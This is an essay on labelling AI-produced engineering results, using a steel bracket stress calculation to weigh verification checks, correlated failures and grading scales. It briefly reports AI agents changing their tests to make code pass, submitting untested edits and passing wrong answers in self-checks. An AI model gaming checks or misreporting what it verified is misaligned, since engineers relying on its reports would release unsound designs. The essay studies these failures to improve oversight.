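# Evidence Labels for AI-Produced Results in Engineering Decisions

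## What an evidence label says about an AI-produced result

An evidence label is a mark on a result that shows which checks the result has passed and who did them. Engineers have long put such marks on drawings, and medicine, forensic science and software have their own grading systems. The idea has attracted new interest because AI agents (programs built on a language model that plan their own steps and run other software) now produce calculations, designs and code faster than people can check them. A label takes little work to add, but its value depends on exactly what it records and how readers use it.

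For example, an AI agent analyses a steel bracket and reports a peak stress of 180 MPa against an allowable stress of 200 MPa. Stress is internal force per unit of area, and one megapascal is one newton per square millimetre. The allowable stress is the most the design rules permit, usually the strength of the steel divided by a safety factor. A design team must now decide whether to release the drawing to a workshop, which will cut metal to it.

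### What has to be right before 180 MPa is right

The agent would normally get its figure from finite element analysis, which divides the part into thousands of small elements and solves the equations of mechanics across them. Verification means checking that the result follows correctly from the model or meets its specification, for example that the solver converged, the units match, and a finer mesh gives the same answer. Validation means checking that the model fits the real bracket in its real use, with the right thickness, load and wall. A result can therefore pass verification but fail validation if the model assumes the wrong wall.

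Wilke (2026), in *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling*, gave a team of AI agents only a photograph of a steel L-bracket. The agents inferred the dimensions, the steel and the load, built a model and wrote an engineering report in 22 minutes, for about a dollar. They also tried three assumptions about how the bracket is fixed to the wall. Under the same load, the peak stress was 799 MPa with the whole back face clamped, 1,651 MPa with the screw holes held fast and 2,024 MPa with the lower screws loose. These differences come from the mounting assumptions, not arithmetic errors, so someone has to inspect the wall to find out how the bracket is actually mounted.

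In a verification check on a coarser mesh, the computed peak stress fell from 1,651 to 1,166 MPa. The peak was at the edge of a fixed screw hole, where the idealised model has a singularity, so the computed stress there depends on the mesh and has no physical meaning. The agents disregarded that peak and based the design check on a hand calculation of the stress at the bend, which gave 480 MPa. So no one can check the claim "peak stress 180 MPa" without knowing the location of the peak.

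The margin is also smaller than it appears. Bending stress in a flat bar varies with the inverse square of the bar's thickness. If the steel is 5% thinner than the agent assumed, the stress rises from 180 MPa to 199 MPa, and if it is 6% thinner, the bracket is over the limit. Wilke's agents misjudged the thickness by 17%, though the error happened to be on the safe side.

### One number under four labels

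If the 180 MPa figure is labeled *unverified draft*, it has not been checked in any way since the agent produced it. The agent may have run a solver to get it, or may have just written a plausible number. The team could reasonably use it to decide whether this bracket shape deserves more work, but for little else.

*Self-checked* means that only the producer has checked the result. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested how reliable such checks are for the kind of code behind the bracket figure. They gave language models 17 finite element programming tasks, let six of the models work as agents that could run, test and revise their programs, and compared the submissions with reference solutions. By their count, 249 of the agents' 926 programs (27%) were wrong. In 28.5% of those failures, the agent's tests shared an error or an unproven assumption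 with its code. One model misread a material parameter, used the same misreading to work out the expected answers, passed its own tests and then failed four of five outside checks. In another 12%, the agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the test, to suit the program. Language models sorted the failures into these categories, and the three judges disagreed on more than half of the cases, so the two shares are rough. In the bracket example, if the agent took the load as 500 N when the specification says 800 N, its hand check will also use 500 N. Both calculations will give 180 MPa, when the true figure is 288 MPa.

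*Tool-checked* means that the result passed a defined automatic check, and the label is almost useless unless it names the check. Engineers routinely run one structure through several analysis programs, and *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that writes the input for three of them from a plain-language description. If all three programs return 180 MPa, a bug in one solver is unlikely to explain the result. But if one agent misread a load and used it in all three input files, the programs will return the same wrong number.

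Different tools catch different mistakes. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes three layers of checks: standard test cases for the solver, a check of the structural model before it runs, and a comparison of the results with the design code. The second layer is needed because language models confuse a beam's span with its total length or mistake the direction of a load. The comparison with the design code alone would pass the bracket, because 180 is less than 200 regardless of where the 180 came from. Tools often check something other than the claim people care about.

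*Independently verified* means that a party that neither produced the figure nor relied on the producer's reasoning has checked it. For example, a second engineer or agent builds a new model from the drawing and the load specification and also gets a result near 180 MPa. Hamdi and colleagues tried a version of this with agents. A tester agent received the task specification and a compiled copy of the program, but not the source code or the coder's conversation. It wrote its own tests and sent back criticism, and only the tester could approve the submission.

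When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it, 6 of 85 submissions were wrong, compared with 15 of 85 when Astra wrote the code alone in a single pass. With the roles swapped, 10 were wrong, compared with 11 for Fable alone. The models could not run their code when working alone, so it is hard to say how much of Astra's improvement came from having a separate tester and how much from running the program. Both agents also worked from the same specification, so if it gives the wrong load for the bracket, an independent check of the calculation will confirm the wrong answer.

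### Five things a label can report

All four labels describe checks. Many marks in use indicate something else, and a reader in a hurry will easily mistake one kind for another.

| What the label reports | How it might read on the bracket | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | "Made by an AI agent" | Whether anyone checked it |
| The producer's stated confidence | "95% confident" | Whether such figures have been right before |
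| Checks performed | "Second solver agrees within 2%" | Whether the check could catch the likely mistakes |
| Strength of the evidence | "Strong for the bend, weak for the mounting" | Whether that is enough for this use |
| Permission for a purpose | "Released for indoor shelves, 20 kg" | The grounds for the release |

A result's origin is the easiest thing for a label to record and probably the least informative. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that tags code changes "created-by-ai". By April 2026 about 90% of changes carried the tag, and a tag that common does little to direct a reviewer's attention.

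Origin matters more as part of provenance, the record of where a result came from and what people and programs did to it. For the bracket, provenance would include the agent, the revision of the drawing, the load document, the solver version and every later edit. Later edits can invalidate a result without anyone noticing. In 15 of the 249 failures that Hamdi and colleagues examined, the agent had changed its program after testing and submitted the untested version. A designer makes the same mistake by moving a screw hole after the analysis and leaving "180 MPa, verified" on the drawing, because that label applies to the bracket as it was before the change.

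A list of checks can also be accurate when the evidence is weak. One agent in the same study tested a computed displacement with a tolerance larger than the displacement itself, so a computed displacement of zero would have passed. The label "Displacement test: passed" would have been true of that program, but it would not have shown that the displacement was correct.

Permission to act on a result depends on the intended use. Wilke's agents redesigned their failing bracket at double the thickness. The new version passed, with a reservation, under a load spread along the arm, but failed when the same load hung from the tip. The same analysis could therefore support releasing it as a shelf bracket and rule out releasing it as a hook.

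IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, has published a proposal for a one-page note to accompany any AI answer that engineers want to reuse. The note gives the claim, the exact source, the scope, the main assumptions, a rule for conflicts between sources, and one check with a named owner. An answer without these stays a draft. The proposal is meant to prevent a familiar problem, in which people keep copying a draft paragraph until it becomes policy, though nobody remembers deciding that it should.

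Wilke adds that a registered engineer must sign the final assessment no matter how accurate the agents become, because the liability is personal. The signature makes the engineer accountable for the bracket, but it adds evidence about the stress only if the engineer checked the analysis.

### Why a 95% confidence figure is not a check

A check is a procedure that could have contradicted the result, as a second solver would have if it had returned 260 MPa. The agent's statement that it is 95% confident in the 180 MPa stress is not a check, because that confidence comes from the same reading of the drawing that produced the stress. An agent that misread the load may be just as confident as one that read it correctly.

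It is also unclear what the 95% refers to. It could be the chance that the solver ran properly, that the stress in the model is below 200 MPa, or that the real bracket will hold on a wall. These are different probabilities, and the team needs the last one.

A confidence figure is only as trustworthy as the checks made on other results. If about 95 of every hundred bracket results marked "95%" turn out to be right, the agent is calibrated, but somebody has to check the hundred brackets to find that out. The figures in Wilke's experiment had no such record. The agents put a band of ±15% around the values they read from the photograph. When Wilke measured the bracket, seven of thirteen values lay outside their bands, and one screw hole was 12.5 mm from the edge, while the agents had put it at 25 mm. Wilke had described the bands as uncalibrated from the start, and two of the seven misses were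 mass figures that inherited the errors in the dimensions. One bracket is also too few to measure calibration. Still, a ±15% band around 180 MPa runs from 153 to 207 MPa, across the limit, and even that would be too narrow if it understated the error as much as the agents' bands did.

Calibrated confidence is still useful for deciding what to check first. If a team has 200 brackets and time to check 20, it makes sense to start with the ones the agent is least sure about. But if the agent gives all 200 a calibrated confidence of 95%, about ten will be wrong, and the team can't tell which ones from the confidence figure.

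### From the label to the released drawing

Reliance means acting on a result, here by releasing the drawing. Over-reliance is releasing it when the true stress is 230 MPa, and under-reliance is sending a correct result of 180 MPa back for a week of unnecessary analysis. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (Aleti, Hoda and colleagues, 2026) separates trust, a person's decision to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, the properties of the system that justify that decision. A label can quickly change the team's trust without changing the bracket.

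This is why automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, matters so much here. An engineer who would normally spend five minutes on a hand calculation at the bend sees "tool-checked" on the report and skips it. If the tool merely compared 180 with 200, the skipped calculation was the only check that could have found the mistake.

A gate is a point in the workflow that a result may not pass until it has met stated checks, so it does not depend on anyone noticing a label. Drawing release is a natural place for one. The gates in Wilke's system can reject a result, pass it, or pass it with a warning that the supervising engineer must resolve before signing. Gates can be badly built, though. In the simpler of the two agent set-ups that Hamdi and colleagues used, an agent could submit its program once its latest run had ended without an error. Nothing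 compared the submitted program with the tested one, and 14 of the 15 untested edits got through in that set-up.

### Why the question is pressing

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. Checking has not kept up with output at the company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of proposed code changes grew 3.1-fold, the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, and the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so this measure shows no damage from the reduced review, though it would miss slow-growing defects. Both cases come from software, but structural engineers may soon also find that results grow faster than their capacity to check them, given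 that Wilke puts the 22-minute bracket analysis at two to four days when done manually. Mathematicians already have this problem now that AI companies release manuscripts in bulk.

Labels can show people who cannot check everything what others have already checked. Whether they are a good way to do this depends on whether they can be made accurate and whether they improve what readers do. If labels are accurate, "independently verified" on the bracket means that someone independent did the work and that 180 MPa is more likely to be right as a result. If labels improve what readers do, a team that sees one releases more of the sound brackets and stops more of the unsound ones than a team that sees only the number. Even an accurate label could do harm if the team reads "tool-checked" as permission to build.

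## What a passed check proves and when a label helps

### Claim, artefact and verdict

The label "Tool-checked" on the bracket report does not distinguish between the claim, the artefact and the verdict, which *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) treats separately. The claim is what the author asserts, here that the peak stress is 180 MPa. The artefact is what the tool runs, here an input file with a mesh, a load and a set of supports. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "converged".

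A well-tested solver makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable. If it reports convergence, the equations in the input file have that solution, within the stated tolerance. But the solver does not check the step from claim to artefact. A person or, increasingly, an AI agent turns the specification into an input file. If that file contains the misread load of 500 N, the solver correctly solves a different problem from the one specified. The same thing happens in statistics when a script leaves out some of the patients or runs a different test from the one in the paper.

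Eigner and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x from zero upwards, is 0.37. They had an AI agent check it with Wolfram Language, which does symbolic algebra; MATLAB, which does numerical and symbolic computation; and Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the axioms. Before running anything, the agent noted that 0.37 could mean exactly 37/100 or a rounded figure from 0.365 up to 0.375, so it checked the two readings as separate claims. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788, and Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB found the right value at x = 1 but could not prove that the function never goes higher, so its result was inconclusive for both readings.

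No tool can determine which reading the author intended. An agent that simply picked the rounded reading would have received an accurate "proved" label, but the label would mislead anyone who used 0.37 as an exact value.

To compare claim and artefact, Eigner and colleagues propose a separate audit that gives each claim one of five verdicts.

| Audit verdict | Meaning | How it might arise on the bracket |
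|---|---|---|
| Faithful | The audit found no difference from the claim | The input file has the specified load, thickness and supports |
| Proof changed | The claim holds, but by another route than the author's | A hand calculation gives 180 MPa; the cited solver run does not |
| Statement changed | The artefact establishes something else | The run covers the bend; the claim is about the whole part |
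| Undecided | Nobody can yet establish whether the two match | The specification leaves open whether 800 N includes a safety factor |
| Not proven | A faithful attempt failed | The solver did not converge under the specified load |

When several labels apply, the worst one counts. A changed statement ranks worst because readers will mistake it for an answer to their question.

The auditor, which may be another AI, works from the original claim and the final files without seeing the builder's reasoning. It translates each file back into a plain sentence and runs perturbation tests, changing one input at a time and repeating the check. For the bracket, increasing the load from 500 to 800 N should raise the stress from 180 to 288 MPa and make the design fail. If the check still passes, it never used the load. Perturbation testing is probably the part engineers could adopt most easily, since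 it needs no formal logic.

The scheme is still a proposal. Eigner and colleagues did not run the audit on their own example. One AI model wrote the formulations for all three programs, so a misreading by that model could have ended up in all of them.

### What the undecidability result rules out

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) studies how AI systems translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. A theorem in the paper is used to argue for keeping a person involved. In one of the paper's examples, a user gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1 and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot corrected the user's wrong factorisation and returned a correct proof. Lean's acceptance shows that the inequality holds, but it is no evidence for the user's argument.

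They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's computer-checked proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, so its bound is weaker. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but referees have to read the written argument separately.

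The theorem concerns definitions that may not refer to anything. Suppose an author picks an equation from a list of all polynomial equations with whole-number coefficients in n and at least nine other unknowns. The author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether N exists for every equation on the list, even with an imaginary device that solves the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. A translator that always returned either a faithful translation or a correct refusal would have to decide this, so no such translator can exist.

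Trying translations until Lean accepts one doesn't ensure that the translation is correct. For the simpler equation x₁ + x₂ = n, every n has a solution, so N does not exist. But Lean's function for the smallest element of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the proof even though the original N does not exist.

Although the problem is undecidable in general, a translator can still be right about every equation that anyone cares about, because the theorem only shows that it must fail somewhere on an infinite list. The translator can also answer "undecided", or write the doubtful assumption into the statement ("if such an N exists") and leave it for someone to settle. Similarly, engineers rely on software every day even though no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops.

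The theorem applies even less to routine engineering checks. A short script can compare the load in an input file with the load in a specification, since both are numbers with units. The bracket problem is hard because its description is loosely worded and omits information, such as how the bracket is fixed to the wall. For this kind of problem, an error rate is more useful than an impossibility proof. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) takes that approach to program specifications by fixing the formal language and scoring translations against known correct ones.

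The theorem is also a weak argument for human review, because a person following a fixed procedure faces the same limit as a machine. The 0.37 example is a better argument, because the person who made the claim knows which reading they meant and is answerable for it.

### How much a pass is worth

Suppose 80% of an agent's results are right, and a check passes 95% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 results, the check passes 76 of the 80 right ones and 4 of the 20 wrong ones. So 76 of the 80 results that get the label are right, and a pass raises the chance that a result is right from 80% to 95%. A fail lowers it to 20%, since 4 of the 20 rejected results are right.

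Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds. It multiplies the starting odds of 4 to 1 by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, which gives 19 to 1, or 95%. A second check with the same rates, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, multiplies the odds by 4.75 again, to about 90 to 1, or 98.9%. If the second check passes exactly the same results as the first, the probability stays at 95%.

The "tool-checked" label doesn't show the odds that the result was correct before the check, or how much a pass multiplies them. If the agent is right only half the time, a result that passes the same check has an 83% chance of being correct, and if the agent is right one time in five, the chance is 54%. A "tool-checked" result is therefore less likely to be correct when it comes from a weaker agent.

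A passed check can be very weak evidence that a result is right. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small vision models that answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. Even if a check like that passed every right answer, a pass would raise the probability that an answer is right from 80% to only 85%.

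Misread specifications also limit how accurate the labeled results can be. Suppose 12 of the agent's 20 wrong results contain computing errors and the other 8 come from a misread load. If a comparison between solvers catches all 12 and none of the 8, then 76 right and 8 wrong results get the label, so about 90% of labeled results are right. Adding more solvers would not raise that percentage.

Whether 95% is enough depends on the use. If releasing a wrong bracket costs nine times as much as holding back a right one, the team should release whenever the chance of being right is above 90%, so one pass is enough. If it costs 99 times as much, the threshold is 99%, and even two independent passes leave the chance just below it. A label that raises the chance from 80% to 85% changes neither decision.

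### Checkers that fail together

The step from 95% to 98.9% assumed that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Software engineers made the same assumption when they proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run in parallel, and the majority output is used. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random cases.

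Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the cases. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

The students had made mistakes in the same parts of the problem. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results at limited numerical precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder, or that testing removes the one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier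 experiment.

The experiment covered one task, with programs of at most about a thousand lines, and most of the programmers had little work experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may improve reliability less than the independence formula predicts. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the study, and the two researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

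Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tested 48 programs in three languages and found 429 cases of joint failure, where 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was again geometrical. One condition depends on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that runs through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

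Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures per million cases from 387 to 131. That average overstates the benefit a little, because one very bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and almost any vote would have removed them. The worst trios still failed on 419 cases, apparently because most of their members shared the circle mistake.

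In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested voting across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting delivered about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when the same model wrote every version. Most of the models tested are well behind current ones.

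Mixing models helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they pick the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. The figure was 87% in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models scored 84% on that paper's test, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, built a fact-checking procedure in which one model audits the findings of others. Using an auditor from a different model family did not make the certified verdicts more accurate or more independent of a single judge's verdicts.

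*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. It compared three stronger models as checkers of other agents' work and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% to 21%. Their independence is hard to judge without their error rates. Two independent checkers that are each wrong on 10% of cases would share about 5% of their combined errors, and two that are each wrong on 30% would share about 18%.

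Agreement between model families is evidence of correctness as long as a right answer is more likely than a wrong one to get it, though the evidence may be weak. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) goes too far in concluding that such agreement is not itself evidence of correctness. In the running example, suppose the second check passes 60% of the wrong results that got past the first, instead of 20%. Passing the second check still raises the chance that a result is right from 95% to about 96.8%.

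A different kind of check should work better than a second opinion of the same kind. When Jin and colleagues had the vision models answer again without seeing their first answer, the models repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of known wrong cases. A narrower test, which asked only about the visual detail that separated the answer from a rival, caught 24% of the wrongly accepted answers but also overturned 12% of the rightly accepted ones. For the bracket, hanging a known weight on a real one and measuring how far it bends could go wrong in different ways from a check with a second mesh.

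Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to observe. An office where one result in five is wrong can test for independence more easily, by running both checkers on a few hundred results with known answers and counting how often both pass the same wrong one.

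### When a label lets more errors through

None of this yet includes the reader, who may check less carefully after seeing a label. Suppose that readers catch a share c₀ of wrong results when they work unaided. The check removes a share d of wrong results, and readers who see the label catch a share c₁ of the wrong ones that got past it. Without any check or label, a share 1 − c₀ of the errors escapes. With both, an error has to slip past the check and then past the reader, so the share that escapes is (1 − d)(1 − c₁). The labelled check does harm when

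(1 − d)(1 − c₁) > 1 − c₀.

The check breaks even when d, the share of errors it catches, equals (c₀ − c₁)/(1 − c₁). If readers catch half of all errors unaided and a tenth once they see the label, this is 0.4/0.9, or about 44%. The table shows how many of 100 wrong results go uncaught at those rates. Its third column assumes the team runs the same check, sends back what fails and does not mark what passes, so readers stay as alert as before.

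| Errors the check catches | No check, no label | Check without a label | Check with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 | 35 | 63 |
| 44% | 50 | 28 | 50 |
| 80% | 50 | 10 | 18 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The last two columns both include the check, so the difference between them is the effect of the label. With these reading rates, more errors get through with the label at every level of d. However good the check is, announcing it cannot reduce the errors among the labelled results unless readers study those results more closely, which a pass mark is unlikely to make them do. The label therefore helps only if it moves readers' effort to where it is more useful.

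Suppose a team has 200 brackets, 40 of them wrong, and a tool that can check only half of the brackets. The tool catches 80% of the errors in its half, so 4 wrong results pass there and 20 remain in the other half. Without labels, readers spread their time evenly, catch half of the errors in each group and miss 12. With labels, they relax on the checked half and miss 3.6 of the 4. If they review the unchecked half no more carefully than before, they miss another 10 there, for a total of 13.6. But if they use the time they save to raise their catch rate on the unchecked half from 50% to 75%, they miss only 5 there and 8.6 overall.

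A small rise in the catch rate on the unlabelled half is enough to break even. With the label, readers miss 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 more errors in the checked half, so they need to find 1.6 more of the 20 errors in the other half, which means raising their catch rate there from 50% to 58%. In general, the label reduces missed errors when the number of errors in the unlabelled group times the rise in its catch rate is greater than the number of errors in the labelled group times the fall in its catch rate.

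A label that appears on every result is nearly useless. If all 200 brackets are "tool-checked", the label cannot help readers decide which brackets to check more closely. They can still shift their effort within each result, from the parts the tool covered to the parts it did not, but only if the label names both, as in "second solver agrees; nobody has checked the mounting". A team may also use the saved time to finish sooner, which can be sensible, but it means accepting more errors in exchange for speed.

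The reading rates here are invented, and only experiments can show how much readers relax. The errors that get past a check are also likely to be harder to spot than average, so even an alert reader may catch fewer than half of them. In that case the unlabelled check is less effective than in the table, and adding a label does less harm.

### Who awards the label

The value of d holds only if every labelled result has gone through the check. Suppose a producer awards its own label and skips the check on half its results. A check that catches 80% of errors then catches only 40% overall, which is below the 44% break-even point. Readers who relax as much as before would be better off with no check and no label.

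Producers have a reason to drift this way. The label speeds up approval or payment, and an honest check takes the producer's time and money, while most of the harm from an unearned label falls on someone else. Once readers learn to discount the label, careful producers also lose the benefit of having earned it.

A process that keeps trying until something passes can cause inflation without any dishonesty. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the AI revises its translation until Lean accepts it, and any accepted proof counts as a success, whether or not it follows the author's argument. Repeated attempts also weaken any check that can pass a wrong result by luck. If a wrong result has a 20% chance of passing on each try, and the revisions change its form without fixing the error, it has a 67% chance of passing within five tries. The share of labelled results that are right then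 falls from 95% with one try to about 86% with five. A label should therefore record how many attempts the result took to pass.

Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows how inaccurate a self-awarded count can be. In spring 2026 it announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations, for which other AI systems had done most of the checking for meaning. Bastounis and colleagues quote outside Lean users who then read the files. One looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find a single statement without a fatal error. Another read the algebraic geometry files and called the claim to have formalised that textbook "simply lying".

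Auditing can give the producer a financial reason to check honestly. If an honest check costs €400 and an auditor re-examines one labelled result in twenty, the penalty for an unearned label has to exceed €8,000 before checking becomes the cheaper option, and it has to be higher still if the auditor sometimes misses the fraud. The auditor also has to start from the original claim, because the producer's log will contain any misreading of it. Eigner and colleagues' rule of freezing the list of claims before any tool runs helps by stopping the producer from replacing a hard claim with an easier one.

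A producer who has to pay for failed brackets has a reason to look for errors, while one who fears only an audit has a reason to complete the required checks, whether or not they are useful. But producers are held liable only when someone discovers a failure and traces it back to them. In the running example, skipping the check raises the chance that a released result is wrong from 5% to 20%. If one wrong result in ten leads to a successful claim, skipping the check raises the chance of such a claim by 1.5 percentage points, so the €400 check pays for itself only if each claim costs at least about €27,000. Heavy liability can also make engineers reluctant to award a label even when the work deserves it, which leads to needless rechecking. An AI agent pays neither fines nor damages, so audits and liability have to apply to the firm or engineer who signs the label.

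## Scales proposed for grading AI-produced results

In 2026 researchers proposed several graded scales that could replace a single mark such as "tool-checked". The scales look similar, with three to eight steps each, but some grade the evidence for a claim, while others grade the record of how people and agents produced it, the kind of check it passed, or the agent itself. In *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) worked out rules for turning such grades into a single number, and their arithmetic is easy to test.

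### Layers and ceilings

The First Principles Framework covers architectural decisions in software, such as which database to use. Suppose a developer asks an AI assistant where to store login sessions, and the assistant recommends Redis, a program that keeps data in memory for speed. The recommendation starts in layer L0, conjecture. It moves to L1, substantiated, once someone checks that the argument fits the known constraints. One constraint might be that sessions must survive a crash, which Redis can meet by saving its data to disk. The recommendation reaches L2, corroborated, when a test supports it, such as a load test on the team's hardware.

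Each decision also has a reliability score from 0 to 1. An L0 decision can score at most 0.35 and an L1 decision at most 0.75, while L2 has no ceiling. A second set of ceilings depends on how formal the support is: 0.70 for informal impressions (F0), 0.85 for a written comparison of the trade-offs (F1), 0.95 for an empirical test (F2) and 1.00 for a formal proof (F3). The lower ceiling applies. Even if ten colleagues all feel that Redis was faster, the score cannot exceed 0.70. Bastounis and colleagues showed that a proof checker can accept a correct proof of something other than the author's claim, so the ceiling for proofs is generous.

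The framework lowers the score of evidence from another setting. It subtracts 0.10 if the evidence is from a similar system at a different scale, 0.40 if it is from a different context, such as an outside benchmark, and 0.90 if it is from an unrelated field. A benchmark run on someone else's servers that would otherwise score 0.80 therefore scores 0.40.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant recommended the software library FastJSON, and three posts on a programmers' forum also mentioned it. All of this was L0 evidence, so under the rules the decision could not reach L1 until someone ran a benchmark. FastJSON turned out to be 40% slower, and the team went back to the standard library. The rule that additional opinions cannot replace a test is useful, and a team can apply it without any scores.

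Gilda and Gilda also require that whoever finalises a decision is outside the process that generated it. For now that means a person, though they allow that an independent agent with separate training data might one day fill this role.

### Why the minimum is the best case

A decision usually rests on several pieces of evidence, and the framework gives the decision the score of its weakest piece. The main example is a decision to use Redis, which rests on three premises. A benchmark shows that Redis is fast enough (0.95), a traffic model extrapolated from a blog post predicts the peak load (0.70), and the vendor's documentation gives the limits on spreading data across machines (0.90).

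| Rule | Score | What it means if the scores are probabilities and the decision needs all three premises |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.85 | Nothing; the true chance cannot be this high |
| Minimum | 0.70 | The best case, in which failures overlap as much as possible |
| Product | 0.60 | The premises fail independently |
| One minus the sum of the failure rates | 0.55 | The worst case, in which no two premises fail together |

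The paper gives the first three scores, and the last follows from the same numbers. Gilda and Gilda rightly reject the mean because it hides the weak traffic model. They reject the product because it "penalizes more evidence", and they describe the minimum as conservative.

If the scores are probabilities, the minimum is the highest possible probability that the decision is sound. The three premises fail 5%, 30% and 10% of the time. If the benchmark and the documentation are wrong only when the traffic model is also wrong, the decision is sound 70% of the time. If the failures are independent, it is sound about 60% of the time (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.90). If no two premises ever fail together, the failures add up to 45% and the decision is sound 55% of the time.

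The gap widens as the number of premises grows. With ten necessary premises at 0.95 each, the minimum is still 0.95, but the product is 0.60 and the worst case is 0.50. Using the minimum, an AI-produced design that depends on ten fairly safe assumptions would get the same score as a design that depends on one.

The framework's own five conditions would allow a more cautious rule than the minimum. They require that a single item keeps its own score, the order of items does not matter, unrelated evidence has no effect, the result never exceeds the weakest item, and improving an item never lowers the result. The product of the scores meets all five, and the fourth makes the minimum the highest score that any rule may give. The paper also proves that the minimum is the only rule of its mathematical family in which entering the same item twice does not change the result. This is an advantage over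 the product, which treats a duplicate as a further risk, but a team can remove duplicates before multiplying.

A better defence of taking the minimum is that the scores are not probabilities. Gilda and Gilda cite possibilistic logic, in which a chain of reasoning is only as certain as its least certain step. If the scores only rank evidence from weak to strong, taking the minimum makes sense, and averaging or multiplying does not. But then subtracting 0.40 for a different context makes no sense either. A team could still use the minimum to find the premise that most needs work, but could not compare it with a release threshold such as the 90% in the bracket example, because that threshold is a probability.

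Gilda and Gilda say that no other rule shows as clearly what to fix, but the product shows it nearly as well. Raising the traffic model from 0.70 to 0.95 increases the product from 0.60 to 0.81, while raising the benchmark to a perfect 1.00 increases it only to 0.63.

The example also breaks one of the framework's own rules by scoring the vendor documentation at 0.90, although it is F1 evidence, which has a ceiling of 0.85. Correcting the score leaves the minimum at 0.70, but replacing the blog post with a load test on production traffic, as the paper advises, would then raise the decision to 0.85 rather than the 0.90 given in the paper. With the corrected score, the product is 0.57 and the worst case is 0.50.

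The example also has no context penalty. If the blog post describes a different kind of site, the traffic model's score drops from 0.70 to 0.30, and so does the score for the whole decision. How the blog post's context is classified matters more than the choice between the minimum and the product.

### Evidence that supports the same claim

Taking the minimum score suits a decision that needs all of its premises, but several pieces of evidence can also support a single claim. Gilda and Gilda discuss the objection that three independent studies, each scoring 0.8, should give more confidence than one. Under their rule, the score is 0.8 whether there is one study or three. By Bayes' rule, if the claim starts at even odds and each study alone would raise its probability to 80%, each study multiplies the odds by 4. Three studies therefore give odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5%.

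They accept the objection and call the rule a deliberate trade-off: "We prefer false conservatism to false confidence." This is a reasonable default for AI-produced evidence, because models often make the same mistakes and agreement among three agents may add little to one agent's result. However, a second check can never raise the score, and a weaker one lowers it. If an engineer adds a rough hand calculation scored at 0.60 to a solver run scored at 0.90, the result drops to 0.60. Deleting the hand calculation restores the score to 0.90, so a producer who wants a high score has a reason to leave evidence out.

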